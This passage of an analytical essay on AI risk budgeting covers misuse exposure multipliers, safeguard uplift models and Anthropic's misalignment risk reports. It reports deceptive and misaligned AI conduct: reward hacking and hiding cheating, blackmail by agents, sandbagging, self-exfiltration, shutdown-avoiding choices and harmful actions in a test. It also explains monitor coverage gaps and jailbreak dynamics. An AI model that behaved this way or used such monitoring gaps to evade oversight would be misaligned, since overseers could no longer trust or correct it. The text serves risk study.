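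All these figures are for public access. To get the harm under another release condition, Anterola and colleagues multiply by the exposure multiplier s, which they build from five parts:

$$s = A \times C \times T \times D + L$$

A is actor access, the share of would-be attackers who can get to the AI model. C is capability retention, how much of the model's dangerous ability is left after refusals and filters. T is throughput, which rate limits can reduce. D is detection failure, the chance that monitoring misses the attacker. L is leakage, the exposure that remains when the other controls work, presumably through routes such as stolen weights. The number of queries affects the result mainly through T.

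Suppose, using invented values, that a tenth of attackers get access, keep half of the dangerous ability, work at half speed and escape detection 40 per cent of the time. Multiplying these gives 0.01. Adding 0.002 for leakage brings the multiplier to 0.012, so several mediocre controls together remove almost 99 per cent of the exposure. Perfect vetting would still leave the 0.002 from leakage.

The multiplication works only if each factor is estimated for the attackers who got past the previous steps. A group that can pass an identity check with a front company is probably also better than most at avoiding detection. Anterola and colleagues partly account for this by giving each tier of attacker its own multiplier. For vetted access, they set A at 0.01 for the least skilled, who would rarely pass an identity check, and near 1 for states, which can pose as legitimate customers.

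Applying the multipliers to the harm in each tier gives these annual totals. The last column shows each total divided by the public total.

| Release condition | Multiplier, least skilled attackers | Multiplier, states | Added harm a year | Share of public harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | 2 | 2 | $135.8bn | 200% |
| Public interface | 1 | 1 | $67.9bn | 100% |
| Public interface with safety filters | 0.60 | 0.45 | $39.3bn | 58% |
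| Vetted users | 0.001 | 0.09 | $0.32bn | 0.5% |
| Internal use only | about 0 | about 0 | under $0.01bn | under 0.02% |

Vetting has the largest effect in this table, removing more than 99 per cent of the harm, while safety filters remove less than half. Vetting also raises the share of harm caused by attacks on large firms, from about a quarter with a public interface to about half, because it keeps out amateurs more easily than professionals.

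How much exposure would be acceptable? Anterola and colleagues take a limit of $1 billion a year, a figure they borrow from California's law on frontier AI, SB 53. The largest multiplier that stays within the limit is

$$s_{\max} = \frac{\$1\text{ billion}}{\$67.9\text{ billion}} \approx 0.0147$$

or about 1.5 per cent of the exposure from public access. For a limit of $500 million, it is about 0.74 per cent. They call these targets for an audit, and stress that nobody has shown that any existing scheme for vetted access meets them.

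The law's billion-dollar threshold applies to a single incident, but Anterola and colleagues apply it to a year's total harm, most of which comes from crimes far too small to be catastrophes. They acknowledge this and use the figure only as an order of magnitude. The difference matters greatly for a risk budget. In their calibration, only disruption of critical infrastructure and strategic compromise on a national scale cause more than a billion dollars of harm per attack on average. Public access adds 1.2 attempts a year at disrupting infrastructure, each with a 0.2 per cent chance of success, and 0.24 attempts a year at strategic compromise, each with a 0.1 per cent chance. Together, these give roughly a 0.26 per cent chance a year that an added attack succeeds. The expected harm from public access to Mythos Preview is 68 times the limit. The same inputs might still fit a budget that caps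 the probability of catastrophe, although a few of the other attacks would also turn out far worse than their average.

### How far to trust the figures

Anterola and colleagues call the multipliers "uncited author priors". To replace them, an auditor would have to measure how often identity checks let impostors through, how often users get past filters and monitoring, how often attackers take over accounts, and how well the weights are protected. Much of this information may not be public.

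The verdict on vetted access is the most sensitive to these guesses. The estimated harm is $0.32 billion, about a third of the $1 billion limit. Raising only the multiplier for attackers of large firms, from 0.9 to 4.7 per cent, would bring the estimate up to the limit, and nobody has evidence that could distinguish between those two values.

The $500 billion baseline has a 90 per cent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and every dollar figure scales with it. The added harm from public access could therefore range from $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion, and the maximum exposure for a $1 billion limit from 7.4 per cent down to 0.74 per cent. The estimates for the ten kinds of attack are not independent, because Anterola and colleagues chose the values to add up to $500 billion.

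About 73 per cent of the added harm comes from the two least skilled tiers of attacker, and this share is likewise a modelling choice. The treatment of defence also matters most for these tiers. The calculation assumes that defenders gain nothing from AI, although it helps them filter phishing emails and patch software. If defensive AI cancelled half of the harm from these two tiers, the total would fall to $43.1 billion. If it cancelled all of it, $18.25 billion would remain, still well above the limit.

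The calculation also underestimates some of the harm because it applies the higher success rates only to the extra attempts, which assumes that criminals already at work would gain nothing from the AI model. If their success rates rose to the same level in the six less sophisticated kinds of attack, the added harm from public access would be about $164 billion.

The success rate is in doubt. Anterola and colleagues also estimate the chance of a complete attack on a large firm by multiplying the chances of success at each stage, most of which they take from Murray and colleagues' ransomware scenario. This gives 8.4 per cent, compared with 60 per cent from the network test, and they don't resolve the difference. At 8.4 per cent, attacks on large firms would add $2.5 billion instead of $18 billion.

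They are confident about one result, that harm from public access exceeds $1 billion a year across the whole range of the baseline. But the range covers only the baseline. If a public interface raised the number of attacks by 0.2 per cent instead of 10 to 20 per cent, the total would be close to or below $1 billion. An increase that small seems unlikely for an AI model that can carry out a network attack on its own, but the 10 to 20 per cent figure is not based on measurement.

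AI autonomy might also undermine the case for counting attackers. Anterola and colleagues base their estimate of extra attempts on the number people already make, and note that this could be far too low once AI systems run attacks at machine speed. One person could then launch orders of magnitude more attempts, and each attacker's computing budget would matter more than the number of attackers. Usage would become a better guide to misuse risk again, if only attackers' usage were counted.

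There is no comparable total for biological weapons, where a single successful attack could kill a great many people. Anterola and colleagues use the same three factors, with casualties instead of dollars, and divide an attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection. They don't calculate a total because there have been almost no attacks to estimate a baseline from, and no validated test covers all six stages. Most existing tests measure knowledge, but some of the hardest stages, such as stabilising and spreading the agent, depend on materials and laboratory skill. An AI model that removes the knowledge barrier may barely change the overall chance of success if the physical stages remain very difficult.

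### Measuring the effect of safeguards

Clymer and colleagues show how a developer could measure part of what the exposure multiplier assumes. Their example is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. In it, a hypothetical developer has an AI assistant that would be dangerous without safeguards, and aims to show that with them the expected harm it adds stays below a set limit. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that worked on the example, explains the motive in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*: a test of safeguards does not help anyone decide on a release unless somebody has worked out what its results mean for risk.

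The developer first asks experts to write harmful requests that someone planning the attack would need to make. A red team, people whose job is to defeat the safeguards, then tries to get the protected assistant to answer these requests. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the unprotected assistant would give). Each red team member's results form a curve that relates hours spent to the number of requests fulfilled.

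Real account bans would interrupt the test, so the developer lets the red team carry on and adds a time penalty whenever a ban would have occurred. The size of the penalty is based on how long a separate team takes to get a new account past the identity checks. The developer then combines the curves and extrapolates from them to estimate how much extra time an attacker needs for any number of requests.

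This estimate goes into what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model:

$$R = a\,D\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

Here R is the expected harm per year, a is the number of attempts per year, and D is the damage from a successful attempt. The function f(t) describes how much time people are willing to spend on an attempt, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. The developer calculates R for a world without the assistant and a world with the protected assistant. The difference is the harm the assistant adds.

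The formula treats safeguards as adding to the time an attempt takes. Suppose a novice needs 60 days to reach a given chance of success with an unprotected assistant. If evading the safeguards would take another 120 days, the novice needs 180 days to reach the same chance with a protected one, and many people would give up before then.

As an invented example, suppose there are ten attempts a year, and anyone who finishes the work has a 10 per cent chance of success. With an unprotected assistant, the work takes 60 days and 30 per cent of people persist that long, which gives 0.3 expected successes a year. With safeguards, it takes 180 days and 2 per cent persist, which gives 0.02. Without any assistant, it takes over a year and 0.5 per cent persist, which gives 0.005. The unprotected assistant therefore adds 0.295 expected successes a year and the protected one adds 0.015, about 5 per cent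 as many. That 5 per cent plays the same role as an exposure multiplier, but the developer can base it partly on tests.

The estimates still depend partly on expert judgement, which supplies the number of attempts, the damage and people's patience. The uplift model also treats the number of attempts as fixed, so the assistant can add harm only by making attempts quicker or more likely to succeed. Anterola and colleagues instead attribute all of the added harm to extra attempts. Murray and colleagues found that no single factor dominated across their scenarios, which suggests that both approaches are too simple.

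The formula does not include ordinary queries, so a billion more requests for recipes would leave R unchanged. The size of the user base can still affect R indirectly, because a larger one includes more people looking for ways around the safeguards, and some of them publish what they find. Someone who would never hurt anybody may post a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards for almost any request, and save every attacker months of work.

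### Updating the estimate after release

For this reason, the developer in the example keeps testing after release. Its policy is to test the assistant before release and proceed only if the estimated risk is below the limit. After release, the red team keeps searching for weaknesses, monitors social media for new jailbreaks and can buy them on black markets, as an attacker could. If the estimated risk is heading for the limit, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access.

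Clymer and colleagues call the one-month figure arbitrary but test it with a simulation. Attempts begin at random times, and at a chosen moment a universal jailbreak makes all the safeguards useless. With their example inputs, the risk exceeds the limit three months after the jailbreak, because people partway through an attempt still have work to do, so a developer who reacts within a month would be in time.

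The delay depends on the kind of attack. If a jailbreak let somebody cause large-scale harm within days, a month would be far too long. Clymer and colleagues leave such threats as an open problem. They also assume that the jailbreak does not change how many people try. That seems optimistic, since a well-publicised way to get dangerous help might attract people who would not otherwise have tried.

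If a developer counts misuse risk by use and misalignment risk by model, therefore, no fixed estimate of misuse risk per use can stay correct for long. The developer would have to recalculate the estimate whenever the red team's results changed, and might find that a month's use had carried much more risk than the developer had counted.

### What the near-zero figure for internal use leaves out

The safety case depends on the AI model behaving in tests as it will after release. Clymer and colleagues list this as a separate claim. Part of their defence of it, for their example, is that a misaligned model would have little reason to help amateurs make pathogens, and that language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. The first reason would not hold for a model that recruits a malicious person for its own purposes, as in Shah and colleagues'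 example. So even an estimate of misuse risk needs an assumption about the model's disposition.

The table of release conditions has a larger gap. Its figure for internal use, under $0.01 billion a year, covers misuse by employees, break-ins by outside attackers and theft of the weights, but not anything the AI model might do in pursuit of its own aims. A developer may well let a model do more internally than any customer would, including giving it access to the developer's own code and computers. Someone who used the table as a complete account of risk would conclude that a company can run any model internally with almost no risk.

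Estimates of misalignment risk have to come from elsewhere, mainly from expert assessments, but their effect on the table can be illustrated with a hypothetical figure. Suppose a model has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a trillion-dollar catastrophe through misalignment, whoever uses it. That adds $1 billion of expected harm, counted once. In the first year, the total for a public interface rises only from $67.9 billion to $68.9 billion, while the total for vetted users rises from $0.32 billion to $1.32 billion and the total for internal use from almost nothing to about $1 billion. Vetted and internal use, which were both under the $1 billion limit for misuse alone, would then be at or above it. Withdrawing the model from its vetted users would remove only about a quarter of the risk.

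## Expert assessments: estimating misalignment risk for each model

The 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe in the last example is invented, and nobody knows how to measure the real chance. Developers rely on expert argument instead. They list the pathways by which a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe and, for each one, ask whether the model would try (its propensity), whether it could succeed (its capability) and whether anyone gives it the access it would need (its opportunity). The result is a verbal rating such as "very low".

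Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, applied this method to the models that Anthropic had deployed by the summer of 2025. They knew of no comparable document from any other frontier developer. Anthropic has since made the exercise a regular one:

| Report | Main models | Pathways | Misalignment rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | several | very low, but not completely negligible |
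| Risk Report, February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | eight | very low but not negligible |
| Mythos Preview update, April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | six | very low, but higher than for previous models |
| Risk Report, August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2" | eight | low |

### Pathways, attempts and successes

In the pilot, Bowman and colleagues were moderately confident that Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals and that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without getting caught. They did not think this was enough by itself, so they also examined the most important pathways individually.

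Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) lists eight pathways to harm. A model could undermine safety research by sabotaging particular projects or by quietly doing worse work than it can (sandbagging). It could help future misaligned models by hiding backdoors in code or poisoning their training data. It could copy its own weights to outside computers, or keep running inside the company without permission. It could also sabotage research at another AI developer or distort decisions in a major government.

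Most of these acts would not be catastrophes themselves, but would make one more likely later. Anthropic gives priority to sabotage that would raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more. To take invented numbers, if sabotage would raise that likelihood from 2 to 3 per cent, a model with a 0.1 per cent chance of committing it adds 0.001 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe. If a risk budget is measured in probability of catastrophe, counting the model's full 0.1 per cent chance of sabotage against it would overstate the model's risk a hundredfold.

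For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) splits each pathway into two questions:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attempt})$$

Evidence about attempts came from audits of the model's behaviour, monitoring during training, trial use inside the company and experience with earlier models. Evidence about success came mainly from tests of monitoring and security. The model's capabilities matter to both, because a model that is good at hiding its reasoning could pass the audits and evade the monitoring.

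The "very low" ratings from February and April do not cover quite the same risk. In February, the threat included innocent mistakes by a model in high-stakes situations, but in April Anthropic excluded "honest mistakes".

### The sum in the August report

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is the most formal of the series. It focuses on Mythos 5 and on Model 2, a somewhat more capable model that Anthropic uses internally and has no plans to release.

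Anthropic defines misalignment as "a latent property of a specific computation" that a model performs in a given context, as the blogger thezvi quotes it in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The total risk is the expected catastrophic harm from all misaligned computations, minus the harm that safeguards prevent. In principle, this counts risk by use rather than by model, because every computation enters the sum. But thezvi does not know how anyone could add up the harm from individual computations, and Anthropic's arguments are mostly about the model as a whole.

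Anthropic sorts misalignment into three kinds. Known misalignment is what experts already have reason to think exists, such as a willingness to get around restrictions in order to finish a task. Unknown pervasive misalignment would appear across a broad range of inputs, so training or testing should have exposed it. Unknown context-dependent misalignment would appear only under conditions narrow enough for the tests to miss. The risk from all three is

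$$R = \sum_i P_i \times H_i \times U_i$$

where P is the probability that a kind of misalignment is present, H the expected harm if it is, and U the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic argues for most of these terms in words. With invented numbers, and with H as a share of one catastrophe, the calculation would look like this:

| Kind of misalignment | P | H | U | Risk |
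|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 100% | 0.01% | 10% | 0.001% |
| Unknown, pervasive | 0.1% | 50% | 50% | 0.025% |
| Unknown, context-dependent | 5% | 1% | 10% | 0.005% |
| Total | | | | 0.031% |

Only P is roughly settled when training ends. If a company gave the model enough extra access to double H in every row, the total would double to 0.062 per cent with the same model weights.

Much of the case for low risk estimates rests on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as reasoning without visible traces or disguising their actions. Anthropic acknowledges that if this is wrong, many of its other claims fail too. It considers unknown pervasive misalignment very unlikely, partly because earlier models have a good record, partly because of results from training deliberately designed to produce misalignment, and partly because an alignment assessment found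 none. Anthropic and thezvi are both less confident about context-dependent misalignment. Thezvi points out that a model could be misaligned only when it is confident that nobody is testing it, or when it has a chance to gain a great deal. This is the waiting model from the discussion of clean records, and the good record of earlier models is weak evidence against it.

For threats it could reverse, Anthropic expects a misaligned model to need several attempts, and expects its monitors to catch at least one. The chance of catching one depends on where the attempts happen. One monitor checks a quarter of the potentially impactful actions that models take through common coding tools, but only 0.2 per cent of other internal traffic that involves tools. If this monitor recognised every misaligned action it checked, which is a generous assumption, and there were no other defences, ten attempts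 through the coding tools would have about a 6 per cent chance of all going unnoticed. In the other traffic, the chance would be 98 per cent for ten attempts and 82 per cent for a hundred.

More use can therefore make a persistently misaligned model easier to catch, and a risk estimate that only rises with use would miss this effect. More use does not help against a single irreversible act, such as a model copying its weights to outside computers, because this monitor reviews traffic afterward. Anthropic argues separately that it would probably detect and limit such an escape, but its critic thezvi is unconvinced.

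### Why the rating rose to "low"

According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, the main reason for the higher rating was a test by the AI Security Institute. In the test, Mythos 5, with its usual safeguards off and access to the internet, engaged in potentially harmful activity against real people and organisations. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts. It thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but chose "low" as a precaution.

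A per-model charge based on this rating would therefore have risen after the developer had deducted it. The same can happen with misuse. In the same report, Anthropic raised its February rating for known biological and chemical weapons after discovering the gap described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

The misalignment rating also has an arithmetic problem. The sum covers three kinds of accidental misalignment, but Anthropic also considers deliberately engineered misalignment and rates its risk as "low". As thezvi notes, this already makes the overall risk at least "low", since a total cannot be smaller than one of its parts. Anthropic's own claims therefore already implied the rating it reached by adding the precaution.

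Verbal ratings make it easy to misjudge a model's misalignment risk. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that alignment risk "remains low". A July copy of the card has "very low" in an otherwise identical sentence. Neither term seems to have a strict definition. If "low" could mean anything from 0.01 to 1 per cent, a developer's risk budget of 1 per cent could cover anywhere from one to a hundred such models.

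The August report appears to be the latest in the series as of late October 2026. Anthropic said in February that it expected to publish one every three to six months, so the next would be due between November 2026 and February 2027.

### What outside reviewers disputed

Most of the outside scrutiny has come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and their risks. It reviewed the pilot in 2025, as did an internal team at Anthropic. Both endorsed the rating but doubted some of the evidence and reasoning behind it.

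METR's objections became more specific in 2026. Anthropic published a separate sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in February, and METR (2026) reviewed a revised version in March. METR found the evidence generally clear but the reasoning weak in several places. Its main disagreement was about how reliably the alignment assessment would detect a misaligned model (the assessment's sensitivity).

Suppose experts give a model a 1 per cent chance of being misaligned, and an assessment then finds no sign of misalignment. The chance falls to about 0.1 per cent if the assessment would catch 90 per cent of misaligned models, but only to about 0.5 per cent if it would catch half. Two sides that disagree about the detection rate could therefore both call the risk "very low" and still differ fivefold on the charge.

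METR has also rejected one of Anthropic's arguments about a different risk, the danger of AI automating research and development. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the February report does not adequately support a "very low" rating for that risk.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request an outside review but had not done so by the time the August report came out. METR reviewed the misalignment section anyway. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during that process. In a heading of *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*,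 thezvi writes that METR questions the method but affirms that the risk is low.

This agreement gives the rating some support, since METR has shown that it will reject a conclusion. But reviewers who work only from a developer's own account can test its reasoning much better than its facts, so the October review supports the rating less than a second, independent assessment would.

### Numerical guesses for future systems

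An AI safety research organisation has offered numbers instead of ratings, although for future systems. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* gives these guesses:

| What the AIs can do for AI research and development | Risk, as an equivalent chance of AI takeover |
|---|---|
| Speed it up threefold | 0.25% |
| Speed it up tenfold | 5% |
| Just manage to automate it fully | 25% |

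In risk-budget terms, the percentages measure expected harm, with one takeover as the unit. A risk "as bad as" a 0.25 per cent chance of takeover is one the author would trade for that chance. Such a risk can include lesser harms, so the percentages are not quite probabilities of takeover.

The guesses are for "basically unmitigated" risk, meaning that the company does nothing specifically about misalignment that is severe but not obvious, though it still takes measures that are useful for other reasons. The author calls the numbers very uncertain and sensitive to the properties of the systems. Even the smallest guess may be for systems more advanced than today's, because according to thezvi, Anthropic believed in August 2026 that AI had not yet doubled the company's pace of progress. However, Anthropic's measure of speed may differ from the one used for the guesses.

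Redwood Research gives three reasons why the risk would grow a hundredfold from the top row to the bottom. More capable AIs are more likely to become severely misaligned without anyone noticing. They are better at escaping control and acquiring power. People will also use them more, supervise them less and give them greater affordances.

Redwood Research compares weaker systems with stronger ones, but the risk from a single model should also rise as its owner trusts it with more work, uses it more widely and gives it greater affordances. Redwood's guesses assume particular affordances, so they don't estimate the risk from a set of weights alone.

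The post also distinguishes the chance of misalignment from the risk. Its author expects severe misalignment to become plausible, with a chance above 5 per cent, substantially before the overall risk without countermeasures exceeds 3 per cent of the harm of a takeover. This is less likely if AIs keep reasoning in text that people can read. For example, a model with a 5 per cent chance of severe misalignment and a risk of 0.25 per cent would, if misaligned, do on average a twentieth of the harm of a takeover. If greater affordances raised that share to a half, the risk would be 2.5 per cent, even if neither the model nor anyone's opinion of its aims had changed.

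A model can be better aligned than earlier models and still pose more risk. Anthropic called Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released, but rated its misalignment risk higher than that of earlier models because it was much more capable and people used it more autonomously.

The number of pathways to consider also depended on how widely a model was released. Anthropic left the two pathways through other organisations out of the Mythos Preview assessment because only a limited group of customers had access. When Fable 5 became generally available, Anthropic noted that this opened new pathways to harm.

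But in August, Anthropic considered catastrophic harm from outside use unlikely compared with harm from use inside the company. If that is right, ignoring how many customers a model has may make a per-model estimate of misalignment risk only slightly wrong, while ignoring what the model can do inside its developer's own systems could make it badly wrong.

### What counts as one model

To deduct misalignment risk once for each model, a developer needs a rule for deciding whether two systems count as the same model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are an easy case because they have the same weights, so a deduction for each would wrongly count one disposition twice. Their affordances and users may still differ.

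Further training makes it harder to estimate misalignment risk for each model. In an experiment that thezvi describes, Anthropic took an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.8 and trained it to seek reward by almost any means. The new version cheated more often on tasks that involved a reward or a grader, including in situations unlike its training. When it was told that someone would check for cheating, it often tried to hide what it had done. It still looked fairly well aligned in situations with nothing like a grader.

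The two versions also behaved differently on impossible coding tasks. The new version cheated much less when the instructions presented the task as a test for cheating, while the behavior of the snapshot from before the extra training hardly changed. An assessment of the original would therefore have been a poor guide to the new version. Anthropic seems to accept the general point, since the February report contains separate alignment assessments for a version of Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals and for Claude Gov, a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

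If every variant needs its own charge, though, there could be very many charges. Anthropic told Axios (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*) that it routinely trains and evaluates many exploratory versions it does not intend to release, including Model 2. Charging in full for each might use up the budget before any release, but charging for none would leave out a model that Anthropic's staff use heavily. Even a single training run produces a series of checkpoints, and most or all of the evidence in Anthropic's reviews before internal deployment comes from earlier checkpoints than the one it deploys.

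A successor is also partly the same model, because it shares data, methods and often mistakes with its predecessor. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that its pilot assessment would apply to future models within a specified scope. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic again used the lack of warning signs in earlier models as evidence, but gave this less weight because the jump in capability from Opus 4.6 was unusually large.

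### Five models at 0.1 per cent each

Suppose a developer runs five models and gives each a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe through misalignment. If the five chances are independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe is

$$1-(1-0.001)^5 \approx 0.5\%$$

If all five would fail from one shared cause, such as the same flawed training data, then either all are dangerous or none is, and the probability is 0.1 per cent. Most real cases probably lie in between. Let β be the share of each model's risk that comes from a cause common to all of them. For k models with a risk of m each, the total is roughly

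$$m\,[\beta + k(1-\beta)]$$

If five models each carry a risk of 0.1 per cent, the total risk is 0.3 per cent when half of each model's risk is shared with the others, and 0.14 per cent when nine tenths is shared. In the second case, a sixth model would add only 0.01 percentage points.

Some evidence suggests that different models' misalignment has shared causes. Anthropic believes that misaligned behaviour from pretraining, the initial stage of learning from a huge body of text, is the root cause of blackmail by Claude models acting as agents. While training Mythos Preview, it also saw some reward hacking (cheating to score well on a training task) of a kind it had seen in earlier runs. But developers can look for flaws they already know about, so these examples do not show how much of the unknown risk the models share.

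If Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview are similar enough for one's good record to be evidence about the other, they are probably also similar enough to share a flaw that has not appeared in either record. A developer who uses this similarity to justify a low risk estimate for each model should not treat their failures as independent.

A shared cause of misalignment lowers the probability of at least one catastrophe, but not necessarily the expected harm. The expected number of misaligned models among the five is 0.005 with or without a shared cause. If each misaligned model could cause a separate catastrophe, the expected harm is also the same. It falls to a fifth only if the catastrophe can happen just once, as with an AI takeover, and five misaligned models are no more likely to cause it than one.

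Shared flaws can also weaken safeguards. Anthropic uses Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 to monitor the internal use of its newer models. If a monitor has the same flaw as the model it watches, it might overlook the behaviour it is meant to catch, and multiplying the two chances of failure would understate the risk. A developer who counts the five models as one because their flaws share a cause would also have to assume that monitoring reduces the risk by less.

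### One rating for a developer and a period

Anthropic's Risk Reports largely avoid having to tell models apart, because the Responsible Scaling Policy has them cover all of the company's deployed models. Anthropic (2023) introduced this safety framework in September 2023 and rewrote it in February 2026. The February report also includes models that Anthropic runs only internally, and treats the company's activities as a whole. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) takes a similar approach across companies, assessing the misalignment risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over a single month.

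Assessing everything a developer runs makes sense when the models share causes of misalignment, monitors and access to the same computers. It also captures changes in use and affordances that a single assessment at the end of training would miss. But a risk budget requires an estimate of the risk each new decision adds, and a company-wide rating does not separate a new model's risk from that of the models already running.

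Successive ratings can't be added either. Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's main internal model in February and was still used as a monitor in August, so if the two reports gave numerical estimates, adding them would count its disposition twice. Keeping only the latest estimate would avoid this, but it would also leave out the risk Anthropic had already taken with models it had since withdrawn. Tracking the total would require a record of which models ran in each period and what they had access to, along with a single estimate of each model's disposition, carried over from report to report.

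## Experiments: how failures depend on the number of queries

Expert ratings such as "low" don't give a failure rate, but researchers can measure one by running a model many times under controlled conditions and counting how often it does something harmful. The results so far suggest that it is too simple to count misuse risk by use and misalignment risk by model. Misaligned acts can become more likely with more use, and part of misuse risk hardly depends on the number of attempts.

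### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

Before releasing a model, a developer might test it on a thousand queries. After release, people may send it a billion a day. A failure that happens once in a million queries would probably not appear in the test, but would then happen about a thousand times a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to predict such failures from a small test like this.

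Language models' responses are partly random, so a model that refuses a query nine hundred times may answer it the next time. Jones and colleagues define the elicitation probability of a query as the chance that a single response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Two queries that a model refused in a test can have very different elicitation probabilities, perhaps one in a thousand and one in a billion, and a record of the refusals alone would not show the difference.

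Most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Let Q(n) be the level that only one query in n reaches, so that Q(1,000) is roughly the elicitation probability of the worst query in a set of 1,000. Jones and colleagues found that

$$-\log Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-\alpha}$$

where C and α are positive constants. Every tenfold increase in n multiplies the left side by the same factor, which is below 1, so Q(n) climbs towards 1. They fit the constants to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and then extend the curve to larger n. The formula comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples.

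Suppose, with invented numbers, that the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6, and it keeps shrinking by a quarter with each further factor of ten:

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001% |
| 1,000 | 0.0001% |
| 10,000 | 0.003% |
| 100,000 | 0.04% |
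| 1 million | 0.3% |
| 1 billion | 9% |

The worst elicitation probability rises about 420-fold between 1,000 and 100,000 queries, but this does not show that risk grows faster than use. If every query is a random draw from the same population, the average elicitation probability does not depend on the number of queries, and doubling the queries doubles the expected failures. A small test, however, gives a poor estimate of that average. In a typical set of 100,000 queries from this example, the ten worst account for about two thirds of the total risk, and a test of 1,000 queries would probably include none of them. A developer who scaled up the average from a typical test would underestimate the total about tenfold. The per-use charge can therefore be badly wrong even where misuse is exactly proportional to use.

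### How accurate the misuse forecasts were

To study misuse, Jones and colleagues chose ten dangerous chemical and nine dangerous biological topics. For each topic, they had a model without the usual refusals write 100,000 queries meant to draw out a particular piece of harmful information. They discarded queries that contained the key term, since a real attacker would not know it. They then measured elicitation probabilities in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models.

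They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries as the test set and forecast the highest elicitation probability among another 10,000 to 90,000, which represented deployment. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72 per cent across all settings. Some forecasts missed by much more, so the average error was a factor of about 50.

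A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the test queries instead of only the worst ones, had an average error of about 250. Its estimates were too low 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the main method. Underestimates matter for a risk budget because they let a developer release a model that the budget should have ruled out.

A per-use charge depends less on the worst query than on the chance that at least one of n responses is harmful:

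$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

Here pᵢ is the elicitation probability of query i. The chance of at least one harmful response can be high even when every pᵢ is low. For example, it would be 99 per cent for 500,000 queries that each had an elicitation probability of one in 100,000. Jones and colleagues forecast this chance from 1,000 test queries for deployments of up to 500,000, and their forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 20 on average. An error of that size could change the 0.36 per cent misuse risk in the earlier worked example to as little as 0.02 per cent or as much as 7 per cent.

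Most of these forecasts are about whether the model will produce one exact sentence, because researchers can calculate that probability without generating any responses. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku answer each query 100 or 500 times and checked whether the key term appeared anywhere in the answer. When no test query had an elicitation probability above 50 per cent but a deployment query did, the forecast predicted this three quarters of the time.

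Forecasting harmful responses, even perfectly, is not enough to forecast harm, because most people who receive one piece of dangerous information do not attempt an attack, and most attempts need far more than one piece.

### Misaligned choices under 100,000 system prompts

Jones and colleagues applied the same method to misaligned actions. Companies that build a product on a language model usually give it a system prompt, a set of standing instructions about its role and tone. The researchers generated about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in 21 fields, such as sales, medicine and education. None was meant to make the model misbehave.

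Under each system prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions with one misaligned option and one acceptable one. Of these questions, 41 were about seeking power, 33 about avoiding shutdown and 33 about moving the model's weights or important information elsewhere. One question was whether it would resist a temporary shutdown for an update. The elicitation probability was now the chance of choosing the misaligned option, and n was the number of system prompts.

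The forecasts of the worst system prompt were off by 5 percentage points on average, but this average includes easier questions, where a misaligned choice was already likely in the test. Where no system prompt in the test had made the misaligned option the more likely choice, the average error was 14 points. For these harder questions, Jones and colleagues also forecast what share of all system prompts would make the misaligned option more likely than not. Those forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 11, while the bell-curve method was wrong by a factor of more than 10,000.

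The model had the same weights under all 100,000 system prompts. Training had already determined how it would tend to respond to each one, but the bad responses appeared only when the model was used. The chance of a misaligned act can therefore grow while the model's disposition stays fixed, as on the rising part of the misalignment curve. The growth here comes from more varied use, so one new product with an unusual system prompt may add more risk than a million more questions to a sales assistant that behaves well.

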